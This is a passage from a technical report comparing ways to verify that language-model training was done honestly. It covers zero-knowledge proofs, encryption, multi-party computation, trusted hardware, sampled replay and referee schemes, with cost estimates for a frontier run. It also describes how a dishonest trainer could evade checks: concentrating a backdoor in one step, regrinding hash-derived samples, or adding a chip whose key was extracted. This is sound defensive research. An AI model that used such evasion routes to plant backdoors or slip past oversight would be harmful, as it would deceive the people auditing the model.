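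VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for every step, so checking is slow too. Xia and colleagues needed 39.7 seconds to check one step of this size, about a hundred times as long as the ordinary training step. Checking all 10,000 in sequence would take 4.6 days. The client could avoid this wait by using a system that folds the proofs together. Akgül and colleagues report that a folded proof of 10,000 steps is 2.6 megabytes and takes a laptop 132 milliseconds to check. They also report a proving time of about two days for rank-8 adapters, but they don't name their model, so that figure is weak evidence about this job.

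**Homomorphic encryption.** CKKS-TRAIN is the best starting point for an estimate, though its network was about a million times smaller than the one in this job. It did the equivalent of roughly 670,000 ordinary operations per second. At that rate, the job would take 27,000 years on one graphics card.

This estimate is too pessimistic, because a small network uses ciphertexts inefficiently and LoRA leaves most weights unencrypted. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024), which fine-tunes the language model BERT under CKKS, explains that full fine-tuning turns the large weight matrices into ciphertexts, while LoRA does this only to the small ones. Multiplying encrypted data by unencrypted weights is much faster than by encrypted ones. But even a thousandfold saving would leave 27 years. The overhead factor is far above the thousands estimated earlier for CKKS-TRAIN because the baseline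 there was a laptop, and here it is a GPU running near full speed.

In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the client keeps the adapter and does the nonlinear steps, while the server multiplies encrypted data by public weights. The server avoids the hardest encrypted operations, but the client has to stay online and compute throughout the run.

**Multi-party computation.** Xie and colleagues also tested VeilTune on reviews averaging 100 tokens. A step with 32 reviews took 283 seconds and 136.9 gigabytes of communication, including 110 gigabytes for activation functions and softmax. Scaling these two parts by the number of values they handle gives roughly 2 to 4 terabytes per step for the 7-billion-parameter model, mostly for softmax on the longer texts. The whole job would need 20 to 40 petabytes, which would take about two to three years to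 send at 3 gigabits per second.

*SecP-Tuning* attributes the communication overhead of private fine-tuning to both softmax and the backward pass. The backward pass adds much less communication when the weights are frozen and public, because each party can multiply its shares by them without communicating. In VeilTune, it adds about a seventh as much communication as the forward pass.

VeilTune would also need exact truncation, which increases communication. It already discarded half its steps at 100 tokens per text, and if truncation failures grow in proportion to the number of products, fewer than one step in a hundred would survive in the larger job. The run would still provide no evidence of integrity, because none of VeilTune, SecP-Tuning and PriFFT has a version that withstands malicious parties.

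**Trusted hardware.** PAL\*M's tests are the closest to this job because they included LoRA fine-tuning of models about this size. At the speed measured there, hashing 10,000 texts would add 24 seconds. The slowdown from confidential mode on a single GPU is less certain. If it were as large as in the slowest eight-GPU test, the job would take about an hour and a quarter.

| Method | Overhead factor | What must be built | Communication | What must be trusted | Who can check the result |
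|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 340 to 700, or up to 1,300 if the trainer repeats every commitment (steps measured, run extrapolated) | A fixed-point version of the model and a proof routine for each kind of operation | 2.6 MB with folded proofs (measured on an unnamed model); up to 1.8 TB of commitments without folding (extrapolated) | Certain hard mathematical problems, the hash function, and the equations and software | Anyone |
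| Homomorphic encryption | 240,000 to 240 million (extrapolated) | Encryption settings, keys, and polynomial replacements for nonlinear functions | Up to 86 TB of encrypted inputs (extrapolated) | The encryption for privacy, and the server for correctness | Nobody, unless the parties add a separate check |
| Multi-party computation | 15,000 to 30,000 at 3 Gbps with semi-honest parties (extrapolated); malicious parties never attempted in the three systems above | Secure versions of all operations, independent operators and fast links | 20 to 40 PB (extrapolated) | Operators who don't collude and, in these systems, follow the protocol | Nobody in these systems; participants if the protocol withstands malicious parties; outsiders only with an added public proof |
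| Trusted hardware | 1.0 to 1.3 (hashing measured, confidential mode extrapolated) | A suitable machine, a reproducible program and a list of expected measurements | Kilobytes per report (measured) | The chip maker, the firmware and everyone with physical access | Anyone with the maker's certificates and the expected measurements |

These factors are for a job with one text per step. Doubling the batch roughly doubles the work for all four, including the baseline. Longer texts increase the work of multi-party computation more steeply, because the number of softmax values grows with the square of the text's length. Multi-party computation also gains more from a faster network than the other methods do. At 100 gigabits per second, sending the data would take 19 to 37 days. If the servers could calculate that fast, the whole job would take about as long as generating the proof on one GPU.

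### Where one-word ratings mislead

In their survey of zero-knowledge machine learning, Peng and colleagues rate these four families on runtime overhead and verification. Homomorphic encryption gets "very high" for overhead and "none" for verification, multi-party computation gets "high" and "limited", zero-knowledge proofs get "moderate to high" and "strong", and trusted hardware gets "low" and "limited (attestation)".

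The runtime ratings put the methods in the same order as the estimates above, but their spacing doesn't match, because "moderate" is a poor description of an overhead factor of several hundred. The ratings also cover training, testing and inference together, and a method that is practical for one forward pass may be impractical for 10,000 training steps. The table has no column for the cost of building a system or for communication, which is the main overhead of multi-party computation. Peng and colleagues discuss communication in their text.

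"Strong" describes how hard it is to prove a false statement, but a reader may think it also describes the statement itself. A zkLLMPoT proof is strong evidence only of a test score. PAL\*M's report, from the "limited" family, supports a much fuller claim about the run but relies on weaker assumptions. A fixed rating can't reflect whether those assumptions are acceptable, because that depends on who owns the machine.

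The "limited" rating for multi-party computation covers an even wider range, from semi-honest protocols, which give nobody evidence of training integrity, to collaborative proofs, which give it to everyone. The survey also lists "cryptographic assumptions" as the security basis of both multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs. For multi-party computation, this omits the assumption most likely to fail in practice, that the operators won't collude.

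Four of the survey's ten authors helped develop VeriLoRA. So people who build proof systems chose the categories, and proofs do best in the category the survey is about. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, and "none" is accurate for plain homomorphic encryption.

*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes rechecking random samples of a computation, gives blunter ratings. It describes zero-knowledge proofs as large and needing complex setup. This isn't true of every design, since Hyrax commitments don't need complex setup and VeriDP's proofs are short. VeriLoRA's commitments are large, at 183 megabytes per step for this model.

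### What it takes to build and maintain each system

The papers don't report how many person-months their systems took to build, so the best guide to the effort is the list of tasks and how many of them must be redone when the model changes.

To use a zero-knowledge proof, engineers first convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic. They choose a scale for each kind of value, check that nothing overflows, and test whether the converted model still learns. Then they write a proof routine for each kind of operation. VeriLoRA has separate routines for matrix products, transposes, element-by-element products, softmax and the SwiGLU activation, and its GPU code also handles the elliptic-curve arithmetic.

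A new model made from the same operations can reuse these routines. VeriLoRA pads every matrix dimension with zeros up to the next power of two, so a slightly larger width can double the table. A width of 4,096 needs no padding, but a width of 4,100 would grow to 8,192. A new activation function or optimizer needs new equations, new lookup tables and another security review.

Current research software makes this harder. Xia and colleagues found that zkLLM's code couldn't handle texts shorter than 1,024 tokens. One of their changes to the code failed a correctness check when they compiled it with a newer version of NVIDIA's tools. A company that relied on such a program would need specialists to maintain it.

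The choice of proof system also affects what the client can do with the result. In *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) recommend choosing a system with five properties: no back-and-forth between prover and verifier, a setup without secrets, a standard format for the equations, short proofs and resistance to quantum computers. They also find that research has concentrated on inference and neglected training and data preparation. A client who wants the proof to cover the cleaning of raw data would probably have to pay for new research.

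With homomorphic encryption, the number of multiplications in a training step determines how large the modulus must be or how often the server must refresh its ciphertexts. A larger modulus requires longer ciphertext polynomials to keep the same security, which slow every operation. The polynomials that replace nonlinear functions must also be accurate over the range of values that training produces.

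The client has to create the secret key, back it up and keep it away from the server. If it loses the key, it loses the trained model. If several organizations own the data, they also have to decide who can decrypt the result, or split the key so that nobody can decrypt it alone. A deeper network or a new activation function changes the number of multiplications, so engineers may have to choose new settings, generate new keys and encrypt the data again.

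Multi-party computation needs secure versions of the same functions, and operators designed for general use may fail in training. Xie and colleagues found that the standard routine for computing $1/\sqrt{x}$ is accurate only when $x$ is between about 0.1 and 100. Some values in the model's normalization layers exceed 100, and almost all of Adam's running averages of squared gradients are below 0.1. With a full set of generic routines, the relative error of the gradient rose from 0.54% to about $8\times10^8$, making the gradient useless. A new architecture therefore requires measuring these ranges again, even if its operations look familiar. Even the worked job would require a change to VeilTune, because LLaMA-2 uses a different activation function from RoBERTa.

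The harder part may be organizational. The client must find independent operators unless it runs one of the servers itself, and VeilTune also needs an independent dealer. Changing the model doesn't affect the contracts with these parties, but a deeper model adds rounds of communication and may force the operators to move their servers closer together.

Trusted hardware runs ordinary training code, so nobody has to rewrite softmax. The provider needs a main processor and a GPU that both support confidential computing, with compatible firmware and drivers. The client needs a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into exactly the same program file every time. Without one, small details such as a date stored in the file can change the hash, and the client can't confirm that the hash in the attestation report belongs to the code it reviewed.

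Somebody then has to publish reference measurements (the expected values) for the program and the firmware, and withdraw them when a flaw is found. Changing the model architecture requires a short code review, a new build and a new reference measurement. If the architecture is in a settings file that the program hashes into its report, the code measurement may not change. Security updates will probably cause more work than new models.

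### Three users with different best choices

Trusted hardware is usually the best starting point for a client who distrusts its cloud provider. A provider that mainly wants to save money gains little from attacking a chip to skip an hour of computation. Protected memory also hides the client's data from the provider's software, which a zero-knowledge proof doesn't do.

The answer changes if the provider owns the machines and has a strong reason to plant a backdoor. A proof that takes 700 GPU-hours may then be worthwhile for a valuable model, as long as the client can let the provider see the data. If the base model is public, the client could instead pay a second company to repeat the job. Both companies would have to use reproducible arithmetic, which slowed Gensyn's training by a factor of five to seven, so the two runs would take 10 to 14 GPU-hours in total, compared with 700 for the proof.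 Repeating the job is better than a proof if the two companies are independent and the client is willing to show both of them its data.

Multi-party computation mainly requires operators with separate owners and a shared interest in privacy, and several hospitals that want to pool their records already meet that requirement. Three hospitals could each run a server and use a protocol that withstands one malicious party. The main obstacle is the size of the model. With PriFFT, You and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layers of models with at most 355 million parameters. A small diagnostic model is realistic, but the 7-billion-parameter job would take years even without protection against malicious parties.

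For the larger model, the hospitals could send encrypted records to one protected machine, and each would release its key only after checking the machine's attestation report. They would have to trust the chip maker, and a neutral company should hold the machine. Alternatively, each hospital could train on its own records and prove that it did so correctly, as the banks do in Xing and colleagues' example of a money-laundering detector. The records would then stay at each hospital, but every hospital would have to do the extra computation for the proofs, and the updates it shares may reveal something about its patients. A hospital that contributes false records would pass all three checks.

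A regulator has the fewest options when the trainer owns its hardware. The trainer's physical access undermines attestation, its control of every server would make multi-party computation pointless, and homomorphic encryption would only hide data that the trainer already has. The regulator is left with a zero-knowledge proof, whose soundness doesn't depend on the trainer's machines.

For a fine-tuning job of this size, the regulator could reasonably demand a proof. A company with 1,000 suitable GPUs could make the proofs in about 45 minutes, plus the time to fold them together. The regulator should insist on a setup without secrets, proofs that courts and other agencies can check later, and a dated commitment to the data and the starting model, made before training begins.

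## Can checking only part of a run, or combining methods, lower the cost?

For the fine-tuning job in the comparison above, a zero-knowledge proof of all 10,000 steps would take about 700 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for the training. A verifier that can accept some risk of missing a cheat may instead check a random sample of steps by replay, running a stretch of training again from a saved checkpoint. Replaying 100 steps of that job would take about 37 seconds of GPU time, but the verifier usually has to see the data and the weights.

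### The chance of missing a cheat

Suppose the trainer commits to the model's state after every step, and the verifier then replays steps that it picks at random. If the trainer altered a fraction $p$ of the steps, a single check lands on an honest step with probability $1-p$. The chance that all $n$ checks do so, and the cheat goes unnoticed, is

$$P_{\text{miss}}=(1-p)^n$$

| Fraction of steps altered | Chance of missing it with 100 checks | With 1,000 checks |
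|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A verifier that never checks the same step twice is slightly more likely to catch an altered one. If the trainer altered $k$ of $N$ steps, the chance that $n$ checks miss all of them is $\binom{N-k}{n}/\binom{N}{n}$. With 100 altered steps out of 1,000 and 10 checks, this is 34.7%, compared with 34.9% when checks can repeat a step.

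To catch a cheating trainer with 99% probability, the verifier needs about $4.6/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of steps the trainer altered. That is 460 checks if the trainer altered 1% of the steps and 4,600 if it altered 0.1%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run if $p$ stays the same. But if the trainer needs to alter only a fixed number of steps, $p$ is smaller in a longer run, so the cheating is harder to catch.

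### Why one altered step can matter

A trainer can change the weights by any amount in a single dishonest step. It could train honestly for 4,999 steps, swap in a model with a backdoor at step 5,000, and train honestly for another 5,000. A verifier who replayed any other step would find nothing wrong.

Someone who compared the checkpoints might notice such a large jump, but smaller changes can be enough. Su and colleagues picked ten inputs and, for each one, tampered with 100 steps of a 10,000-step run. The model's answer changed as intended for all ten. By the formula, 100 random checks would miss this much tampering 37% of the time.

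Sampling works better against a trainer that wants to save money, because such a trainer has to skip many steps to save much. In the set-up that *Trusting What You Cannot See* analyses, checking 5% of the work has an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the steps.

The trainer must commit to its checkpoints before anyone draws the sample, or it could fake only the steps that won't be checked. It also must not be able to redraw the sample. If the sample depended only on a hash of the commitments, the trainer could keep changing a detail in a faked checkpoint until the sample missed every altered step, as a prover can with hash-based challenges in a zero-knowledge proof. With 100 checks, this would take about three attempts if 1% of the steps were altered and about 38,000 if 10% were, and a computer can make that many in well under a second. OVIG, the system Su and colleagues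 built, therefore relies on public randomness.

The commitments must also include the delivered model, because a trainer could perform every step honestly and then hand over different weights. Dallachiesa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that finds a list of prime numbers and adds them up. A dishonest operator could find every prime correctly but report a false total, and spot checks of the primes would all pass.

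### From proof-of-learning to OVIG

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer records its batches and intermediate weights, and the verifier replays some of the updates and accepts them if its own weights are close enough to the recorded ones. The scheme needs a tolerance because honest results differ between chips, and the difference grows with the number of steps replayed at once. Su and colleagues tested how far an attacker could exploit that tolerance. Every attack passed verification on a 4-billion-parameter language model with replays of 2,000 steps, and on an image classifier with replays of only 10 steps.

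Srivastava and colleagues proposed optimistic verifiable training in 2024, which removes the tolerance. The trainer calculates at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and logs its rounding decisions. An auditor who follows the log gets identical weights on a different GPU. "Optimistic" means the customer accepts the result unless somebody disputes it. The main drawback is the size of the log. Su and colleagues calculate that this method requires about 1,150 times as much storage and transmission as OVIG and adds 4.75 times as much computation.

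OVIG goes back to using a tolerance but applies it to gradients instead of weights. A committee member loads the committed state at the start of an interval and repeats the training steps. The member calculates two gradients on the same batch, one with its own final weights and one with the trainer's. It compares the differences between the two gradients with limits at 23 percentiles, because an average could hide a large change to a few numbers. The limits are three times the largest differences seen between honest runs.

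Su and colleagues tested OVIG on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. It caught every case of dropped data, stale gradients, undeclared low precision and altered inputs. They also designed an attack that pushes the gradient towards a chosen answer as far as the limits allow. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this attack succeeded for 86% of its targets without any check and for none under OVIG. These results apply only to the intervals that the committee opens. In the set-up with the published overhead, that is 25 of 500, so a trainer that tampers with a single interval escapes detection 95% of the time.

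Su and colleagues calculated this overhead as 14.3% more computation than unverified training, for a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of the model's parameters with a committee of five. The figure seems low, because five members who each replay 5% of the run would together repeat 25% of the training.

Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the trainer's storage from 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. Full training with AdamW would need much more than 46 gibibytes, even with long intervals. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the weights and both running averages take about 48 gigabytes per checkpoint in 32-bit numbers, or 24 terabytes for 501 checkpoints.

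Besides an honest majority on the committee, OVIG relies on a deposit, some or all of which the trainer loses if any opened interval fails. To make cheating unprofitable, the amount at risk must exceed

$$\frac{S+(1-d)\,V}{d-f}-R$$

Here $S$ is the computing cost that cheating saves, $V$ is any other value the trainer gets from cheating, $d$ is the chance of detection, $f$ is the chance of rejecting an honest run, and $R$ is the payment for the job. Su and colleagues give a deposit of about $493 for their example, which seems to cover only the saved computing. If a backdoor in one interval were worth $1 million to the trainer, and $d$ were 5% and $f$ 0.5%, the formula would give a deposit of about $21 million.

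OVIG also wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals when Su and colleagues applied limits set on one dataset to another. At the highest rate, an honest trainer with 25 opened intervals would fail the audit 24% of the time if such errors are independent, so the limits should be set separately for each dataset. The committee must also see the training data, which rules OVIG out for patient records.

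### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) replay updates on the trainer's own machine so that nobody else has to see the data. A monitoring program writes a record of each update to a signed chain. The record contains hashes of the batch and the optimizer state, and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The program draws a random number only after writing the record, and uses it to decide whether to replay the update, with a probability of 1%. A verifier later checks the signatures, the links between records and the results of the replays.

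The records also contain hashes of every short sequence of tokens in the data. If a passage's hashes aren't among them, the verifier can conclude that no recorded update used that exact wording, although the search would miss a paraphrase.

An ordinary hash of all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program first shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, then hashes the result. Suppose a row has three weights and the program records only the first plus twice the second plus twice the third. Changing one weight always changes that sum, so the trainer has to alter at least two weights to hide a change, for instance by raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1. With $l$ such sums per row, the trainer has to alter at least $l+1$ weights.

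Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two H100s took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The detection tests used smaller models with 100 million parameters. Replaying 1% of the updates caught nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of data, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

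Liu and Sharma spread this tampering evenly over the run, but a trainer that puts it all into one update escapes detection 99% of the time. They argue that a trainer couldn't repeat the run until the checks miss the tampering, because that would take about 100 full runs. That is true for a trainer that alters about 460 updates, but one that alters a single update will probably pass on the first attempt. Their other safeguard, in which the verifier registers each attempt in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure, is more useful here.

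The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is also much weaker than their test results. In a replay, the program compares the fingerprints, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If a hidden change alters 100 of 2 billion weights but not the optimizer state, the guaranteed chance of catching it is 1% × 100 / 2 billion, or 5 in 10 billion. On a 100-million-parameter model, they searched for harmful changes that the fingerprint would miss, but it registered every change they report.

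The most questionable assumption is that the monitoring program is secure, even though it runs on a machine the trainer controls. The security proofs assume a cryptographic system that proves the program ran correctly. To save time, the working version instead uses obfuscation, which scrambles the program to stop the trainer from extracting its secret keys or altering it unnoticed. A trainer that did either could sign a false record of the whole run. Obfuscation of this kind has a poor history, since cryptographers extracted the key from an influential 2002 design within two years. It may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, the application Liu and Sharma have built, but it is weak protection against a trainer with money and a strong motive to cheat.

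### Two trainers and a referee

A customer can catch even a single altered step by giving the whole job to two trainers. In *Verde* (2025), each trainer commits to its checkpoints, and a referee looks for the first disagreement if the results differ. The referee can do this by bisection, comparing the two commitments halfway through the run and continuing with the second half if they match or the first half if they don't. For 10,000 steps, this takes 14 comparisons.

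The referee then looks inside the disputed step for the first operation, such as a matrix product, on which the trainers disagree. It repeats only that operation, which reduces its computation and communication about a hundredfold compared with repeating the whole step. One check is enough because the trainers agree on everything before the first difference, including the input to the disputed operation, so anyone can work out which output is right (*Game of Coding*, 2026).

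The referee does very little computation, but the customer pays for two complete runs. Honest trainers must also get identical results, which requires the slower, reproducible arithmetic that Gensyn used. Which optimistic methods suit training and add little overhead is still an open question, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

### Trusted hardware that checks ordinary GPUs

Replay also works with a protected processor as the verifier. The trainer can then use GPUs without a confidential mode, and nobody outside needs to see the weights. In *GOAT* (2020), the protected processor chooses the random numbers for each batch, re-runs some steps while the GPU continues training, and signs the final model if it finds no fault. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022) cites a result for such schemes in which a trainer that did 90% of its rounds honestly had a 1% chance of escaping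 detection. By the sampling formula, that requires checking 44 rounds.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* gives the protected processor a larger role. The processor keeps the official copy of the weights and the optimizer state, adds the privacy noise and applies every update. The GPU supplies only the gradients, so it can't leave out the noise or alter the optimizer's running averages. But a false gradient still affects the model if that step isn't checked.

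A single processor can't hold a large language model in its protected memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes AFTUNE, a system that avoids this limit by dividing the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. During training, the provider saves the values that pass between blocks and sends hashes of those values to the customer. The customer later picks blocks, and a protected processor in the provider's data centre recalculates them from the saved values. Neighbouring blocks share these values, which connects every block to the customer's data and the published hash of the base model.

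This recording added 11 to 36% to the training time in full fine-tuning of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The protected processor needed 21 to 122 seconds to check each block. Ordinary training of the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,048 texts took about a minute, while checking every block one after another would take roughly two hours. Checking only a sample of blocks keeps the system practical, but it leaves the system open to attacks concentrated in a few blocks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* calculates that if the provider changes the weights in only one block, the customer has to check half of all blocks for a 50% chance of catching it.

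AFTUNE therefore needs neither special GPUs nor access to the weights, but the provider still sees the customer's data. The customer must still trust the processor's maker, and the provider's physical access to the processor remains a weakness.

*DarKnight* (2022) checks every matrix product instead of a sample, and also hides the data from the GPUs. The protected processor mixes inputs with random noise and sends the mixtures to different GPUs. Suppose the input is 3, the noise is 4, and the layer multiplies by 5. The processor sends 3 + 4 = 7, 3 + 8 = 11 and 3 + 12 = 15, and gets back 35, 55 and 75. The first two answers differ by 20, so the result for the input is 35 − 20 = 15. The last two also differ by 20, and give 55 − 2 × 20 = 15. If one GPU returns 56 instead of 55, the two calculations give 14 and 18, and the mismatch exposes the error.

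The third mixture is needed only for this check. An attacker who controls all the GPUs and knows how the protected processor mixed the numbers could still change the answers consistently. The protected processor must also do all the nonlinear operations, such as the activation functions.

### Proofs for sampled or disputed steps

A trainer that can't show anyone its data could give zero-knowledge proofs for only the sampled steps. Balan and colleagues describe two systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that prove randomly chosen parts of a training run. In the 10,000-step job, proving 100 steps with VeriLoRA at 253 seconds each would take about seven hours on one GPU instead of 29 days. The verifier wouldn't see the data or have to trust a protected processor, but the risk of missing a cheat would be the same as with replay.

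A proof could also settle a dispute between two trainers. The referee would find the first step on which they disagree, and each trainer would then have to prove its version of that step, which only the honest one could do. Proving the step would take minutes, and the referee would see neither the data nor the weights. Both trainers would still need to see the data, because otherwise neither could repeat the other's work and dispute it.

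The trainers would also have to use the proof's fixed-point arithmetic for the whole run, or the proof would need a tolerance that a dishonest trainer could exploit.

### Trusted modules in multi-party computation

Communication is the main obstacle to multi-party computation, and protecting against malicious parties requires more of it. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a small trusted module next to the GPU in each of two servers. The modules generate the random values, such as Beaver triples, that the servers would otherwise get from an outside dealer. They also attach the secret tags that expose false shares.

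For one use of BERT-Base, a small language model, they estimate that this reduces the material prepared in advance from 37.6 gigabytes to under 1 megabyte, and the total time on a local network from 43.9 to 3.8 seconds. These figures come from a performance model, not a finished chip, and cover only inference. Training would add the backward pass and weight updates.

The modules remove the dealer and most of its traffic, but they weaken multi-party computation's original guarantee that no single machine can read the inputs. Xue and colleagues state that the modules see the inputs when they run a model. They also note that having a module evaluate the nonlinear functions directly would be slightly faster, with no formal loss of confidentiality. A cheating server can still stop the computation.

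### When assumptions add up and when they back each other up

Combining two methods can make the evidence more or less dependable than using one alone. The system of Xue and colleagues is dependable only if at most one of its two servers is malicious and its modules resist attack. If each of these assumptions had an independent 5% chance of failing, the system would have a 9.75% chance of failing.

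With two trainers and a referee, only one trainer needs to be honest for the referee to find the other's mistake. If each trainer independently has the same 5% chance of being dishonest, both would be dishonest in only 0.25% of cases.

A second trainer strengthens training integrity but weakens confidentiality. Both trainers see the data and have to keep them secret, so the chance of a leak rises to 9.75%. The same trade-off applies when a verifier requires two kinds of evidence for one run, such as an attestation and a zero-knowledge proof. A forger has to defeat both, but a flaw in either could reveal the data.

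The 0.25% also depends on the two failures being independent. Two trainers with the same owner could agree on a false result, leaving the referee no disagreement to settle. Two protected processors from the same maker could share a flaw, so using processors from different makers is safer.

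## What do these costs imply for the largest training runs?

Of the four approaches, only trusted hardware could, with current methods, verify every step of a frontier training run (one at the limit of what developers can afford) for a modest share of the training cost. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would need about a thousand times the training compute, and possibly far more. Training under multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption would be far too slow to be practical.

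### A reference run

Developers rarely publish the details of their largest training runs. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4, and newer runs have probably used more. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* gives better-documented figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The reference run below uses 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and all its other figures are assumptions or follow from them.

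| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Published estimate for Grok 4 |
| Accelerators | 100,000 H100 GPUs | Assumed |
| Speed per GPU | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | Assumed, about 40% of the rated speed |
| Duration | 145 days, or 347 million GPU-hours | Calculated |
| Model | 1 trillion parameters in 128 blocks, with 25,600 numbers per token | Assumed |
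| Data | 83 trillion tokens | Calculated from 6 operations per parameter per token |
| Steps | 1 million, each with 83 million tokens and lasting 12.5 seconds | Assumed |

The model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token. Many frontier models use a mixture of experts instead, and part of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so the reference run is simpler than a real one.

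### Proving a million steps

At an overhead factor of 1,000, proving every step would take 347 billion GPU-hours. The cluster that trained the model in 145 days would need almost 400 years to produce the proof. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed for the fine-tuning job, the proof would cost about $700 billion, compared with about $700 million for the training.

The factor of 1,000 comes from LoRA fine-tuning, and it could be higher or lower for pretraining. Pretraining changes all the weights at every step, so the trainer can't reuse commitments to frozen weights, which raises the factor. But the computation needed to open the weight commitments is spread over 83 million tokens instead of 2,048, which lowers it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a much higher estimate of about 500,000 from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

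A trainer willing to use 10% more compute could prove one step in 10,000, or 100 steps of the reference run. By the sampling formula, if the trainer tampered with 1% of the steps, those 100 checks would have a 37% chance of missing every tampered step. At an overhead factor of 500,000, the same extra compute wouldn't be enough to prove a single step.

The commitments alone take substantial compute. If commitment time keeps growing at the rate that Liang and colleagues found for models with up to 13 billion parameters (124 to 142 seconds per billion), committing to a trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 34 to 39 GPU-hours, which is trivial for one finished model. However, a trajectory proof needs commitments to the weights and both of AdamW's running averages after each step. Over a million steps, these commitments take 103 to 118 million GPU-hours, about a third of the training compute, not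 counting the proofs themselves. A trainer that plans to prove only a sample of the steps would do better to store ordinary hashes during the run and make these commitments only for the sampled steps.

An outcome proof is still practical at this size. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a model with 104 times as many parameters as another took only 8.3 times as long to prove. If that trend continued to a trillion parameters, a proof for a text of 512 tokens would take about 16 minutes. If the time instead grew in proportion to the parameters, it would take about 2.8 hours. Either would be negligible compared with training, though the proof would show only the model's score.

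### Joint and encrypted training

In the three-party protocol described earlier, each party sends 8 bytes for every number in the output of a matrix product. The reference model's forward pass produces about 29.5 million such numbers per token. For a training step of 83 million tokens, each party therefore sends 20 petabytes in the forward pass, and the backward pass roughly doubles the total to 40 petabytes.

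The activation functions need far more communication. If each of the 13 million activations per token needed one 432-byte comparison, they would add 470 petabytes per training step. Over a 100-terabit-per-second connection between the parties' data centres, sending the data for one step would take about 11 hours, and for the whole run about 1,300 years. These estimates leave out softmax, truncation and protection against malicious parties.

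More bandwidth would shorten the transfers but not the waiting between rounds. A model with 128 blocks would need about 19,000 rounds per step at VeilTune's rate of about 150 rounds per block. With a round-trip delay of 40 milliseconds, the waiting would add about 24 years, or 12 if both parties always send at the same time.

Homomorphic encryption would make the data 256 times as large, based on the earlier estimate of 1,024 bytes per encrypted number. The weights and both running averages would take up 3 petabytes and fit in the 8 petabytes of memory on 100,000 GPUs. But the server also has to keep the layers' outputs for the backward pass, which would take up 2.5 exabytes per step.

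The method is too slow anyway. At the speed of CKKS-TRAIN, the small encrypted network described earlier, 100,000 graphics cards would need about 240 million years to finish the training. Even if the method became a million times faster, they would need about 240 years.

### A hundred thousand attested chips

Trusted hardware would add far less, perhaps 10 to 30%, although nobody has published a measurement across many machines in confidential mode. Encrypting each message adds a small delay, and these delays would add up in a simple ring of 100,000 GPUs, which would need about 200,000 exchanges to combine one set of gradients. Real systems need far fewer exchanges because they spread each copy of the model over many GPUs. With 1,000 GPUs per copy, only 100 copies have to combine their gradients, which takes 198 exchanges in a ring.

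The volume of data matters more. In this arrangement, each GPU would send about 4 gigabytes of gradients and 11 gigabytes of intermediate results to other machines at every step, and receive the same amount. At the 10 gigabytes per second reported for encrypted transfers, this would take 1.5 to 2.9 seconds, adding 12 to 23% to a 12.5-second step if none of it overlapped with computation. Encrypted transfers within each machine would add more time. Encrypting the direct links between GPUs would also require newer chips than the H100.

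Hardware failures complicate the evidence. If a GPU or its share of the server fails once every six years on average, a cluster of this size has about 46 failures a day, or 6,600 during the run. After each failure, the training program must check the replacement machine's attestation, exchange new keys with it, and resume from a checkpoint. A verifier who recorded the chips at the start needs an updated list, with a reason for each change. Otherwise a trainer could extract a chip's signing key, add that chip to the cluster, and claim it was replacing a failed one.

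The program also has to hash the model's full state to keep the chain of evidence unbroken across each restart. That state is 12 terabytes of weights and running averages, stored as 32-bit numbers.

One compromised machine can corrupt the model, because its false gradients are added to those from the other machines. If each of the 12,500 eight-GPU machines had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was compromised. The training program could limit the damage by comparing gradients from different machines, but the verifier would have to check that part of the program too.

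A chip can also return a wrong number even if no one has tampered with it. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't check whether the chip multiplied correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list how to distinguish such silent errors from cheating as an open problem, and it affects any scheme that replays steps. An honest trainer with 100,000 chips would need to explain an occasional mismatch in a way that a dishonest trainer couldn't copy.

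### What more machines can shorten

Proving steps in parallel reduces the time needed but not the total compute. With 100 million GPUs, proving the reference run would take 145 days instead of 400 years.

Running the proof in parallel doesn't reduce the energy it needs. If each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the training run uses about 490 gigawatt-hours. The proof would use 1,000 times as much, or 490 terawatt-hours, which is roughly as much electricity as Germany uses in a year.

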